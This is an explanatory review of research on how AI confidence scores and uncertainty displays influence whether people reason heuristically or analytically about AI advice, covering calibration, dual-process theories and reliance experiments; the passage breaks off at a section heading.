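# How uncertainty information shapes heuristic and analytical reasoning about AI predictions

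## Confidence scores, heuristics and analysis: the basic ideas

Some AI systems that advise people on decisions also show how likely their advice is to be wrong. Suppose someone without medical training has to say whether a certain food can carry the bacterium listeria. An AI system answers yes, either with no further information or with the label "60% likely to be right". Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people hard medical questions, each with an AI reply, and one of the four groups saw a bar beside every reply that showed how uncertain the reply was.

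The mark might send the person back to the question, to look up the bacterium or test the AI's explanation. It might also just lead the person to give the answer less weight. Sixty per cent is not much better than a coin toss, so the person might drop the AI's answer and go with a hunch, having learned nothing more about listeria. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) cites qualitative evidence from Prabhudesai and colleagues that uncertainty displays can move people from heuristic towards analytical reasoning. Whether they generally do is an open question. An AI prediction is a label, number or answer that an AI system offers to a person who makes the final decision. An uncertainty display is any number, picture or wording that accompanies the prediction to show how likely it is to be wrong.

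### Where the number comes from

A confidence score is the system's stated probability that its prediction is correct. In a classifier, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels, the score comes out of the same calculation as the label. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

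Softmax converts a model's raw scores for each label into probabilities. The label with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and that probability becomes the confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If two labels have raw scores of 1.4 and 1.0, softmax gives about 60% and 40%. This calculation uses only the raw scores, so the 60% isn't checked against how often such predictions are right.

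A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products, so researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 before the correction and 0.9 after it. The corrected figure still applies to only one wording, though a true answer can be worded in many ways. Developers can also measure confidence without token probabilities, either by prompting the model to state its confidence as a number or by having it answer the same question repeatedly and measuring how well the answers agree.

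Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). A percentage in a chat window is therefore often generated text, like the rest of the reply. Villavicencio and colleagues also got the scores for their bars by prompting GPT-4o mini for a figure between 0 and 100%. The method matters because a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

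### Calibration

Take 100 predictions that all carry the mark 80%. If about 80 of them are right, the marks are calibrated. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Calibration describes a group of predictions. It leaves open which 20 of the 100 are wrong.

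Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every prediction and is right 70% of the time. Its scores don't help a user decide which predictions to check. A second model might assign 95% to half its predictions and 45% to the other half, and be right at those rates. It would also be calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but its scores would show which predictions most need checking.

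Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a system's confidence differs from its accuracy. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a system assigns 80% confidence to 100 predictions, of which 70 are correct, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are correct, the error is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

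AI systems vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image and document classifiers of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, and tended to be overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, language models start out reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes their calibration worse. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. Someone who sees an answer given with "60%" confidence in a chat window usually can't tell whether such answers are right 60% of the time.

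A single confident mistake is weak evidence of bad calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a network mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%. Even a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong on about 17 of every 100 predictions it makes with 83% confidence.

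### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at 50%, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to find out the result of the toss in advance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains that a coin from a stranger involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the next toss depends on chance, and we don't know whether the coin is biased, though more tosses would reduce that ignorance.

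The same issue arises when an AI predicts a quantity and its uncertainty is given as a range instead of a percentage. In Holstein and colleagues' study of house prices, the AI's advice was an interval, so 3% uncertainty on a $100,000 house gave $97,000 to $103,000. The interval may be wide because similar houses sell for very different prices, or because the model's training data contained few houses like this one.

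The distinction affects whether a case is worth studying further. If the 60% reflects a gap in the training data, a person who knows the neighbourhood or the patient can supply the missing information. If it reflects chance, rereading the same facts will help little, so more analysis is not always better and it may be more sensible just to trust the prediction less. Experiments have separately tested how people react when a display shows the source of the uncertainty.

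The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap in the data can become separable when the designer adds another measurement, so what counts as irreducible depends on which measurements the model is given. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the standard definitions also contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain. They also cite tests in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A display that shows the two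 estimates separately may therefore repeat nearly the same information.

### Heuristic and analytical reasoning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking by how much they demand of working memory, the limited store in which a person holds information while using it. Heuristic reasoning, or Type 1, demands little because a cue triggers a judgement directly. Analytical reasoning, or Type 2, demands a lot because the person has to keep a supposition separate from their current beliefs and work out what would follow from it. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend this definition in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They no longer use the common names System 1 and System 2 because those names suggest that the brain has exactly two systems.

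In the listeria case, a person reasons heuristically if they see the 60% confidence score, feel that the answer is unreliable and go with a hunch. Reasoning analytically would mean asking what would have to be true for the AI to be wrong, and comparing that with the explanation on the screen.

Evans and Stanovich treat speed and bias as typical of heuristic (Type 1) thinking, and slowness and correctness as typical of analytical (Type 2) thinking, but they don't make these traits part of the definitions, as popular accounts do. They also call it a fallacy to blame all errors on Type 1. For example, if a confidence score is well calibrated, the rule "take the AI's answer whenever it is marked 90% or more" will be right at least nine times in ten and takes almost no mental effort, while someone else can spend ten minutes carefully building a case for a mistaken first impression. Evans and Stanovich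 say that Type 1 thinking does well in "benign" surroundings, where familiar cues are reliable, and badly in "hostile" ones, where the cues are poor or somebody has arranged them to exploit the unwary. By that standard, a calibrated display is a benign cue, but an overconfident one is hostile and will mislead people who simply read off the number.

Some cases fall between heuristic and analytical reasoning. Evans and Stanovich allow that Type 2 thinking can be careful or casual. A person who consciously compares a confidence score of 60% with a personal cut-off of 70% uses a little working memory but never examines the case. Judged by mental demand, this comparison is a heuristic. Some psychologists reject the division altogether and argue that a single process produces both intuition and deliberation. This dispute matters less for research on uncertainty displays, because on either view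 researchers can ask whether seeing the uncertainty information led a person to work through the evidence.

### The judge-and-advisor experiment

Most experiments on AI advice borrow a procedure from research on advice between people. Many AI researchers adopted it around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. The judge studies a case and gives a first answer, sees the AI prediction, with or without an uncertainty display, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this order in 20. The participants were lay people or online crowd workers in 20 of the 22.

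Reliance means using the AI's prediction as one's own decision. Overreliance is accepting a prediction that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, eight sequences can occur, which Raees and Papangelis set out in full:

| First answer | AI prediction | Final answer | Counts as | Did judge and AI disagree at first? |
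|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | no |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | yes |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | yes |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | yes |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | yes |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | no |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no |

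The last column matters because agreement is ambiguous. A judge who ends up with the AI's answer may have followed it or may have held that answer all along. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance only over disagreements:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's answer and $y^{H}$ the human's. If a person disagrees with the AI on 40 cases and adopts its answer on 26, reliance is 65%, however many other cases they agreed on from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is similarly strict about overreliance and counts it only when a person gives up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one. Under the broader definition, a person who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong counts too, so rates of overreliance from different studies are not always comparable.

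For quantities, researchers measure how far the judge moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a person first values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, their weight of advice is 0.5 because they moved halfway to the AI's estimate. Holstein and colleagues showed participants a range, so they used its midpoint as the AI's estimate in this calculation.

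The first answer makes these measures possible, but it requires all participants to think about the case before seeing any advice, which a hurried person at work may not do.

### Inferring how someone reasoned

Suppose two people each give a correct first answer, see a wrong AI prediction marked 60%, and keep their own answer. One rechecked the evidence and found the AI's mistake, while the other ignores any prediction marked below 70%. Both belong in the same row of the table because their outcomes are the same, even though they reasoned differently. Researchers can't measure this reasoning directly, so they have to infer it from the traces it leaves.

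Psychologists can learn something about the two types of thinking by interfering with one of them in the laboratory. In a classic task, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. Evans and Stanovich report that participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was not. Time pressure, or a second task that fills working memory, makes people rely more on belief and reason less accurately. This pattern suggests that people lost the use of a process that relies on working memory, because one would expect more random guessing if the task had only become harder.

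Studies of AI advice mostly infer how people reason from what they say and do. Researchers ask participants to talk while they decide, which can reveal considerations that their choices don't show, though participants may have nothing to report about an intuition. Choices are informative when several predictions have the same confidence score. If ten predictions are all marked 60%, a person who accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones is using something besides the score, while a person who treats all ten alike may be using only the score.

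Response time is an unreliable sign of whether someone reasoned intuitively or analytically, though it is easy to record. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn against inferring intuition from a quick response, because choices also take longer when the options are hard to tell apart. Once they accounted for this in two data sets, neither type of choice they compared was systematically faster. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each invite a wrong intuitive answer. An uncertainty display adds a further problem because it takes time to read.

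Checking the AI's answer is stronger evidence of analytical reasoning. Villavicencio and colleagues gave participants optional web links and an optional search tool, so opening a source showed that a participant was looking beyond the AI's reply. It does not show what they made of the source, and a person can think hard about a case without opening anything. Researchers can also ask participants how much effort a decision took, and five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded mental demand. However, a confusing display can raise that rating even when participants give the case no extra attention.

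## What theories of reasoning predict about a displayed probability

Opening a source or reworking a case takes effort, so people don't do it for every AI answer. Theories of reasoning differ on what prompts people to make that effort. Psychologists developed most of these theories for puzzles, moral dilemmas and charts, and their predictions about AI advice are extensions that still need testing.

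### How does a person know when to start thinking?

In Evans and Stanovich's default-interventionist account, Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, and Type 2 thinking may then intervene to approve or replace it. Type 2 thinking often doesn't intervene, because people tend to save effort once they have an answer. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates this with two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red (a 10% chance), and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red (a 9% chance). People often choose the large tray because they see more red marbles in it. On the default-interventionist account, they stop at that impression and never compare the proportions.

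With AI advice, the default might be the AI's answer, and a low confidence score seems like an obvious reason to intervene. But De Neys points out that the account doesn't explain how people know when to deliberate, which is the "switch" problem. A person facing the trays should deliberate if their intuition conflicts with the proportions, but they can only find out whether it does by working out the proportions, which is already deliberation.

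De Neys considers several explanations of what makes people start deliberating and rejects them. A separate monitoring process could compare the intuitive answer with the deliberate one, but it would need the deliberate answer first. Both kinds of thinking could run all the time, but then people would waste effort on easy problems, and the fast process would have to wait for the slow one. A little low-effort deliberation could check for conflict, but if that is reliable, it's unclear why anyone would need the more effortful kind. Or perhaps people who have an intuition deliberate only when something outside prompts them. This idea is at least coherent, and it would make a warning on a screen very important, but some people do find the right answer without any prompt.

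The difficulty comes from the assumption, which De Neys calls exclusivity, that people can reach some answers only through deliberation. Without that assumption, intuition can supply both competing answers, and the conflict between them can start deliberation. Bago and De Neys found some evidence for this when they asked people for a quick first answer to reasoning problems and then a considered one. People often gave the correct answer at the first stage, though many struggled to justify it until they had deliberated. De Neys suggests that through schooling and practice, reasoning that once took effort, such as comparing fractions, becomes intuitive, but concedes there is little direct evidence for this.

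### De Neys's model, step by step

A problem sets off one or more intuitions. Each favours an answer and has a strength between 0 and 1, which can grow and fade. In the marble task, the number of red marbles favours the large tray and the proportions favour the small one. The mind then compares the two strengths automatically, without using working memory, and the result is a level of uncertainty:

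$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.5, while 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.9. If there is only one intuition, or if both favour the same answer, uncertainty is 1 minus the strength. If a problem is too new to trigger any intuition, uncertainty is 1, its maximum.

Deliberation starts when $U$ reaches the deliberation threshold. Below that threshold, the stronger intuition becomes the answer. A person can therefore have some doubt about an answer and still give it without deliberating.

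Once deliberation has started, a person may suppress one of the intuitions, work through a procedure such as long multiplication, or look for reasons. The results change the strengths of the intuitions, and therefore $U$. Deliberation stops when $U$ falls below the threshold again, but $U$ doesn't always fall. Someone who looks for a reason to prefer the large tray and finds none will trust that intuition less, which may bring it closer in strength to the competing intuition and prolong deliberation.

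People also sometimes deliberate only to justify their initial intuition. If they find an argument for it, the intuition gets stronger, their uncertainty drops, and they stop deliberating without seriously considering the other answer.

### The same display can start or stop analysis

We can apply De Neys's model to the listeria question by treating the AI's answer as one of the two intuitions. The numbers in this illustration are invented, including the deliberation threshold of 0.7, and nobody has measured how strongly people are drawn to an AI's answer.

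Suppose the AI answers yes, and two people lean towards no. One has a mild hunch, with a strength of 0.5. The other once worked in a food laboratory and leans strongly, with a strength of 0.9.

| Strength of own leaning (no) | Display | Pull of the AI's answer (yes) | $U$ | Does the person deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | answer only | 0.9 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.5 | answer with a low confidence score | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes |
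| 0.9 | answer only | 0.9 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.9 | answer with a low confidence score | 0.4 | 0.5 | no |

Without a score, the person with the hunch accepts the AI's answer. A low score makes that answer not much more convincing than the hunch, so the person starts to think. The score has the opposite effect on the former laboratory worker. An answer without a score would have conflicted with a strong belief and made them look again. With a low score, they can easily dismiss the answer, and if it is right, they miss the chance to find out.

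This reversal would occur even if the score cut the AI's pull to the same level, 0.5, for both people. Uncertainty would then be 1.0 for the person with the hunch and 0.6 for the laboratory worker, so only the first would deliberate. A high score can also prompt deliberation. If the laboratory worker normally gives the AI's answers a pull of only 0.5, their uncertainty is 0.6, but a "97%" that raised the pull to 0.8 would raise their uncertainty to 0.9. It is harder to get someone with no leaning to deliberate. Their uncertainty is one minus the AI's pull, so a low score would have to cut that pull to 0.3 or less.

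Even when the score starts deliberation, the person may not examine the case. Suppose the person with the hunch wrongly recalls that freezing kills listeria. Their leaning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while the AI's pull stays at 0.6, so uncertainty drops to 0.65 and they stop and answer no. If they had instead learned about listeria from a medical source that supported the AI, the AI's pull might have risen to 0.95 while their leaning stayed at 0.5, and uncertainty would have dropped to 0.55.

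The example also depends on the formula, which De Neys thinks is probably too simple. Two feeble intuitions of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two powerful ones of 0.9, and it seems odd that people would work equally hard to resolve both conflicts. De Neys suggests that one could multiply by the strengths:

$$U = (1 - |I_1 - I_2|) \times I_1 \times I_2$$

With this version, the person with the hunch has an uncertainty of 0.27 both with and without the low score, because the score makes the conflict closer but also weaker. The laboratory worker's uncertainty still falls sharply, from 0.81 to 0.18. So this formula still predicts that a low score can discourage analysis, but in this example it no longer predicts that a low score can encourage it. De Neys leaves the choice between the formulas to future experiments.

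### Feelings of rightness and falling standards

Several psychologists replied that research on metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking, had already explained when deliberation starts. In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) argue that an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness. People usually accept the answer when this feeling is strong and often think again when it is weak. Competing answers weaken the feeling, as in De Neys's model, but it also depends on how quickly and easily the answer came to mind. They add that researchers gave up exclusivity long ago, so De Neys is partly attacking a view that few still hold.

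They also point out that people can be sure an answer is wrong. Asked whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana, most people would confidently say no, even if they didn't know the capital is Gaborone. De Neys's model doesn't account for this feeling of wrongness, because it treats a weak intuition only as a source of uncertainty. The difference could matter a lot for AI advice. If a chatbot gave Edinburgh as the answer and marked it 95%, people would reject it at once, and the score would probably only lower their opinion of the chatbot.

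Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, call De Neys's deliberation threshold "mysterious". They list many factors that affect how long people reason and what they answer, including time pressure, instructions, relevant knowledge, anxiety and how much a person enjoys thinking. If these factors change the threshold, the example's value of 0.7 can't be right for everyone, or for the same person throughout a day.

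They also object that in De Neys's model, people keep thinking for as long as uncertainty stays above the threshold, so a problem that nobody can resolve would keep them thinking forever. Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model avoids this with two stopping rules. People stop when their confidence in an answer reaches the level they want, which drops as time passes. They also stop when they reach a limit on how long they will spend. For example, a person might want to be 85% sure at first, settle for 70% after a minute, and give up after two minutes. At the time limit, they may say "I don't know" instead of giving an answer they don't trust. People can also turn to outside help.

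The idea that people lower their standards as they think is a better fit for AI predictions whose uncertainty comes from chance. A person who sees "60%" on such a prediction may think for a while, lower their standards and give the answer they would have given anyway. In that case, the display would slow them down without improving the decision.

Neither reply explains how a displayed probability would produce a feeling of rightness. The probability describes the AI's chance of being right, while the feeling concerns the answer in the person's own mind. Newman and Thompson allow that explicit beliefs about a task also guide thinking, and "this system is only 60% sure" could be one of them. But a person can believe this and still feel that the AI's answer is right, especially if they had thought of the same answer themselves.

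### Reading the display is a task too

People can read a confidence score carefully or at a glance. In 2018, Padilla and colleagues proposed a framework for how people make decisions with visualisations such as charts and maps. According to the summary in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), people usually begin with a coarse visual impression that needs little working memory (Type 1), and turn to slower analysis when the task or the incentives justify the effort (Type 2). The standard example is a chart with two bars, where the viewer has to decide whether the average is closer to 2 or to 2.2. A Type 1 reader judges the midpoint by eye, while a Type 2 reader reads the height of each bar, remembers both and calculates the average.

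A person may read an uncertainty bar beside an AI's answer heuristically, by noticing that it looks rather empty, or analytically, by reading off its value and comparing it with the values on earlier answers. Analytical reading takes more working memory, but all of that effort goes into the bar rather than the case the AI's answer is about. A complicated display could even leave less working memory for thinking about the case.

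Goldwyn, Padilla and colleagues turned the framework into a computer simulation. They wrote two programs that estimate the average of two bars by repeatedly choosing where to look next, until another look is no longer worth the effort. The Fast program stores one rough estimate of the midpoint, while the Slow program estimates each bar separately and stores both values. Over 9,610 runs each, Fast was right 92% of the time and Slow 98%. Much of that gap comes from the researchers' choice to add noise to Fast's first look but not to Slow's.

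Goldwyn and colleagues then made the programs' memory decay. Heavy decay hurt Slow much more than Fast, because Slow has to remember one bar's height while it reads the other. A small amount of decay made both programs more accurate, because it left them less certain, so they took more looks before answering. When readings were shifted towards the numbered marks on the axis, Fast's accuracy fell sooner than Slow's. These results show how uncertainty could lead to further inspection and how careful reasoning could fail, but only within the designers' assumptions. The programs were not fitted to human data, and neither can switch to the other's method. The researchers propose adding a controller that would switch from Fast to Slow when uncertainty passes a threshold, which is close to De Neys's idea.

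### Is checking worth the effort?

In a rival account, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to analyse by weighing, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from it. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. Overreliance is then a strategy that people choose when checking takes more effort than it is worth.

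A simple formula shows where a confidence score would enter. If $p$ is the AI's calibrated confidence, $q$ the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, $B$ the value of being right and $C$ the cost of the effort, checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,q\,B > C.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a right answer earns 50 cents, checking fixes 80% of errors, and a person will check only if they expect to gain at least 5 cents. For an answer marked 95%, the expected gain is $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 50 = 2$ cents, so they accept it. At 60% the gain is 16 cents, so they check. If a right answer earned only 1 cent, they wouldn't check in either case. They also wouldn't check if the uncertainty came from chance, because checking would fix almost no errors. A low score can therefore give people a reason to check, but it doesn't make checking any easier.

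Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

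In the first experiment, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones, which took the most work to solve alone. The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which are harder to check. People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlights. The third experiment made errors very obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

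Two further experiments looked at benefits. In the first, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last, the researchers measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, people gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

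The effect of the bonus is hard to explain with De Neys's model, because a bonus changes neither the person's own leaning nor the AI's pull. The model could account for the effect if a bonus lowered the deliberation threshold, but it would explain very little if the threshold could be adjusted to fit any result. The cost-benefit account also has its own version of the switch problem. To judge whether checking is worthwhile, a person needs some idea of how likely the AI is to be wrong, which they may have to guess unless a calibrated score is displayed.

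The maze experiments don't show whether people would use a displayed probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested explanations, not confidence scores, and deliberately withheld the AI's accuracy from participants. Their explanations were also unusually good, because a path drawn through a wall shows exactly where the AI went wrong, which a score of 60% does not. They measured how often participants accepted the AI's errors, and inferred from those choices that participants were weighing the effort of checking.

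### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that a theory of reasoning now needs more than two kinds of thinking. Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning done by AI outside the brain. People can use it to support their own thinking (cognitive offloading) or adopt its answer with hardly any scrutiny (cognitive surrender). The theory predicts that fluent and confident answers encourage surrender, while ambiguous or contradictory ones can make people deliberate. Presumably, a low confidence score can also make people deliberate.

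In three experiments, participants answered seven questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

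The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy, but people who often used the chatbot still did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In the third, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. This agrees with the maze result that rewards reduce overreliance, although Shaw and Nave's experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback.

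Wrong advice lowered accuracy even when people received rewards and feedback. Accuracy in that group was 64.2% on a question without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was available and set to give wrong answers. In the control group, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%. Rewards and feedback improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the loss from wrong advice. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

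It's harder to say how much of this was surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and more than half the answers in the first experiment were wrong even without AI. Many people who "followed" a wrong answer may have already believed it. In De Neys's model, two intuitions that favour the same answer leave little uncertainty, so these people would have had no reason to deliberate. The 14-point fall in accuracy in the first experiment is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, but some of them may have been convinced by its explanation. The experiments also didn't display uncertainty, so they can't show whether a low probability would have made people less likely to follow wrong answers.

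Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, object that cognitive surrender is an old phenomenon with a new name. They compare it to a patient accepting a confident doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, and they expect that a confident human adviser would have produced similar results. They also think "System 3" is the wrong name, since a person can surrender only to something outside their own mind. They favour a rival theory, System 0, in which AI shapes thinking by filtering what people see before they ask anything.

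Their comparison with doctors is plausible, but they haven't run the experiment with a human adviser. They also cite Glickman and Sharot's finding that AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deferring to AI is nothing special. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person. A calibrated confidence score would help people recognise those cases, and they could then defer on purpose without examining the evidence.

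### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

All of these accounts except the cost-benefit one start from a division between intuition and deliberation, which some psychologists reject. Keren and Schul criticised two-system theories in 2009, as did Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). One of their main objections is that the supposed features of each type don't reliably occur together. If there were two types, fast thinking should also be effortless and unconscious, and slow thinking effortful and conscious. But an experienced driver brakes quickly, with little effort, and on purpose. The feeling of rightness that Newman and Thompson describe is conscious, yet takes no effort to produce. Ackerman and Morsanyi note that an answer can be almost automatic for an adult and laborious for a child.

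Evans and Stanovich's definition avoids this objection because it is based only on working memory. But this makes the theory harder to test with AI advice, because people can respond slowly or have a conscious reason without using working memory heavily.

Single-process theories hold that intuition and deliberation differ in degree. In one common version, people gather evidence for each answer until one is far enough ahead. A confidence score would then be another piece of evidence. A high score for the answer a person already favored would lead to a quick decision, while a low score would leave the answers close together, and the person would take longer to decide. If people slow down when they see a doubtful prediction, as some say they do, this theory would explain the slowdown without a switch between two kinds of thinking.

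De Neys regards this dispute as separate from the switch problem, because a single-process theory also has to explain why people think more about some problems than others.

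## What people say while they decide: think-aloud and interview studies

To find out whether a displayed probability makes people examine a case, researchers can run a think-aloud study, in which participants say whatever comes to mind as they decide. The researchers then transcribe the speech and code it by labelling each remark with its subject or the kind of reasoning it expresses.

Suppose two people reject an AI valuation of a house marked "60% likely to be right". One says, "That's hardly better than guessing. I'll go with my own figure." The other says, "Only 60%. Maybe it doesn't know about the new kitchen. What did the house next door sell for?" Their choices are the same, but their words suggest that only the second person used the score as a reason to think about the house itself.

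Transcripts also preserve the order in which reasons came up. In an early example, *Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer, 1988) used verbatim transcripts of three expert physicians talking through a difficult and risky medical decision to trace how each built up the decision. When people talk through an AI prediction, the order can show whether they began to question the evidence only after noticing the score or already had doubts.

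### Seventeen people and three decision aids

Much of the argument that uncertainty displays prompt people to reason analytically goes back to *Understanding Uncertainty*, by Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023). They had 17 lay people think aloud while making decisions with three systems: an interactive visualisation, a system that gave a machine-learning model's predictions without showing how uncertain they were, and the same model-based system with uncertainty information added. The researchers could then compare what people said with and without that information.

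They concluded that the uncertainty information "forced participants to slow down and think analytically about their decisions". They said this made people more vigilant and reduced their over-reliance on the system.

What people say supports some steps of this account better than others. A recording shows how long someone took, and a transcript shows whether they mentioned other possibilities or compared pieces of evidence. Vigilance is harder to infer, because someone who says "I need to be careful with this one" may just trust the system less, without studying the case.

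Overreliance is even harder to establish from what people say, because somebody has to know which predictions are wrong. In the blog post *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered AI*, Hullman (2023) argues more generally that researchers can judge the quality of decisions only if they specify what is uncertain, which responses people can choose from, and how to score each response once the truth is known. Some studies instead set "subjective" tasks, such as helping a friend decide whether a house's list price matches its valuation, and let participants judge what matters. Without a scoring rule, researchers can see that people relied on the AI less, but not whether they were right to. Hullman does not object to exploratory studies that only describe how people approach a decision, and think-aloud evidence is best suited to that use.

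Having each participant use several systems has its own problems. Someone who has already used the system without uncertainty information knows the task better by the time they use the version with it, and may say more about the evidence for that reason. Researchers can deal with this by varying the order of the systems. It is harder to stop participants from guessing what the study is about. If they see the same system again with one thing added, most will realise that the researchers are interested in the addition, and will probably talk about it.

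Seventeen people are also too few to tell how common the change is. Suppose one person in ten ignores uncertainty displays altogether. The chance that a random sample of 17 includes nobody like that is

$$0.9^{17} \approx 0.17,$$

or about one in six. A study of this size can easily miss a sizeable minority. It can still establish that a kind of reasoning occurs at all, since one clear transcript is enough for that.

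Other researchers have since treated the slowdown as a goal and used uncertainty displays as a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people pause before they can use the AI's answer. The value of this approach depends on whether people spend the extra time thinking about the case or interpreting the display.

### Intuitions that lead people to override the AI

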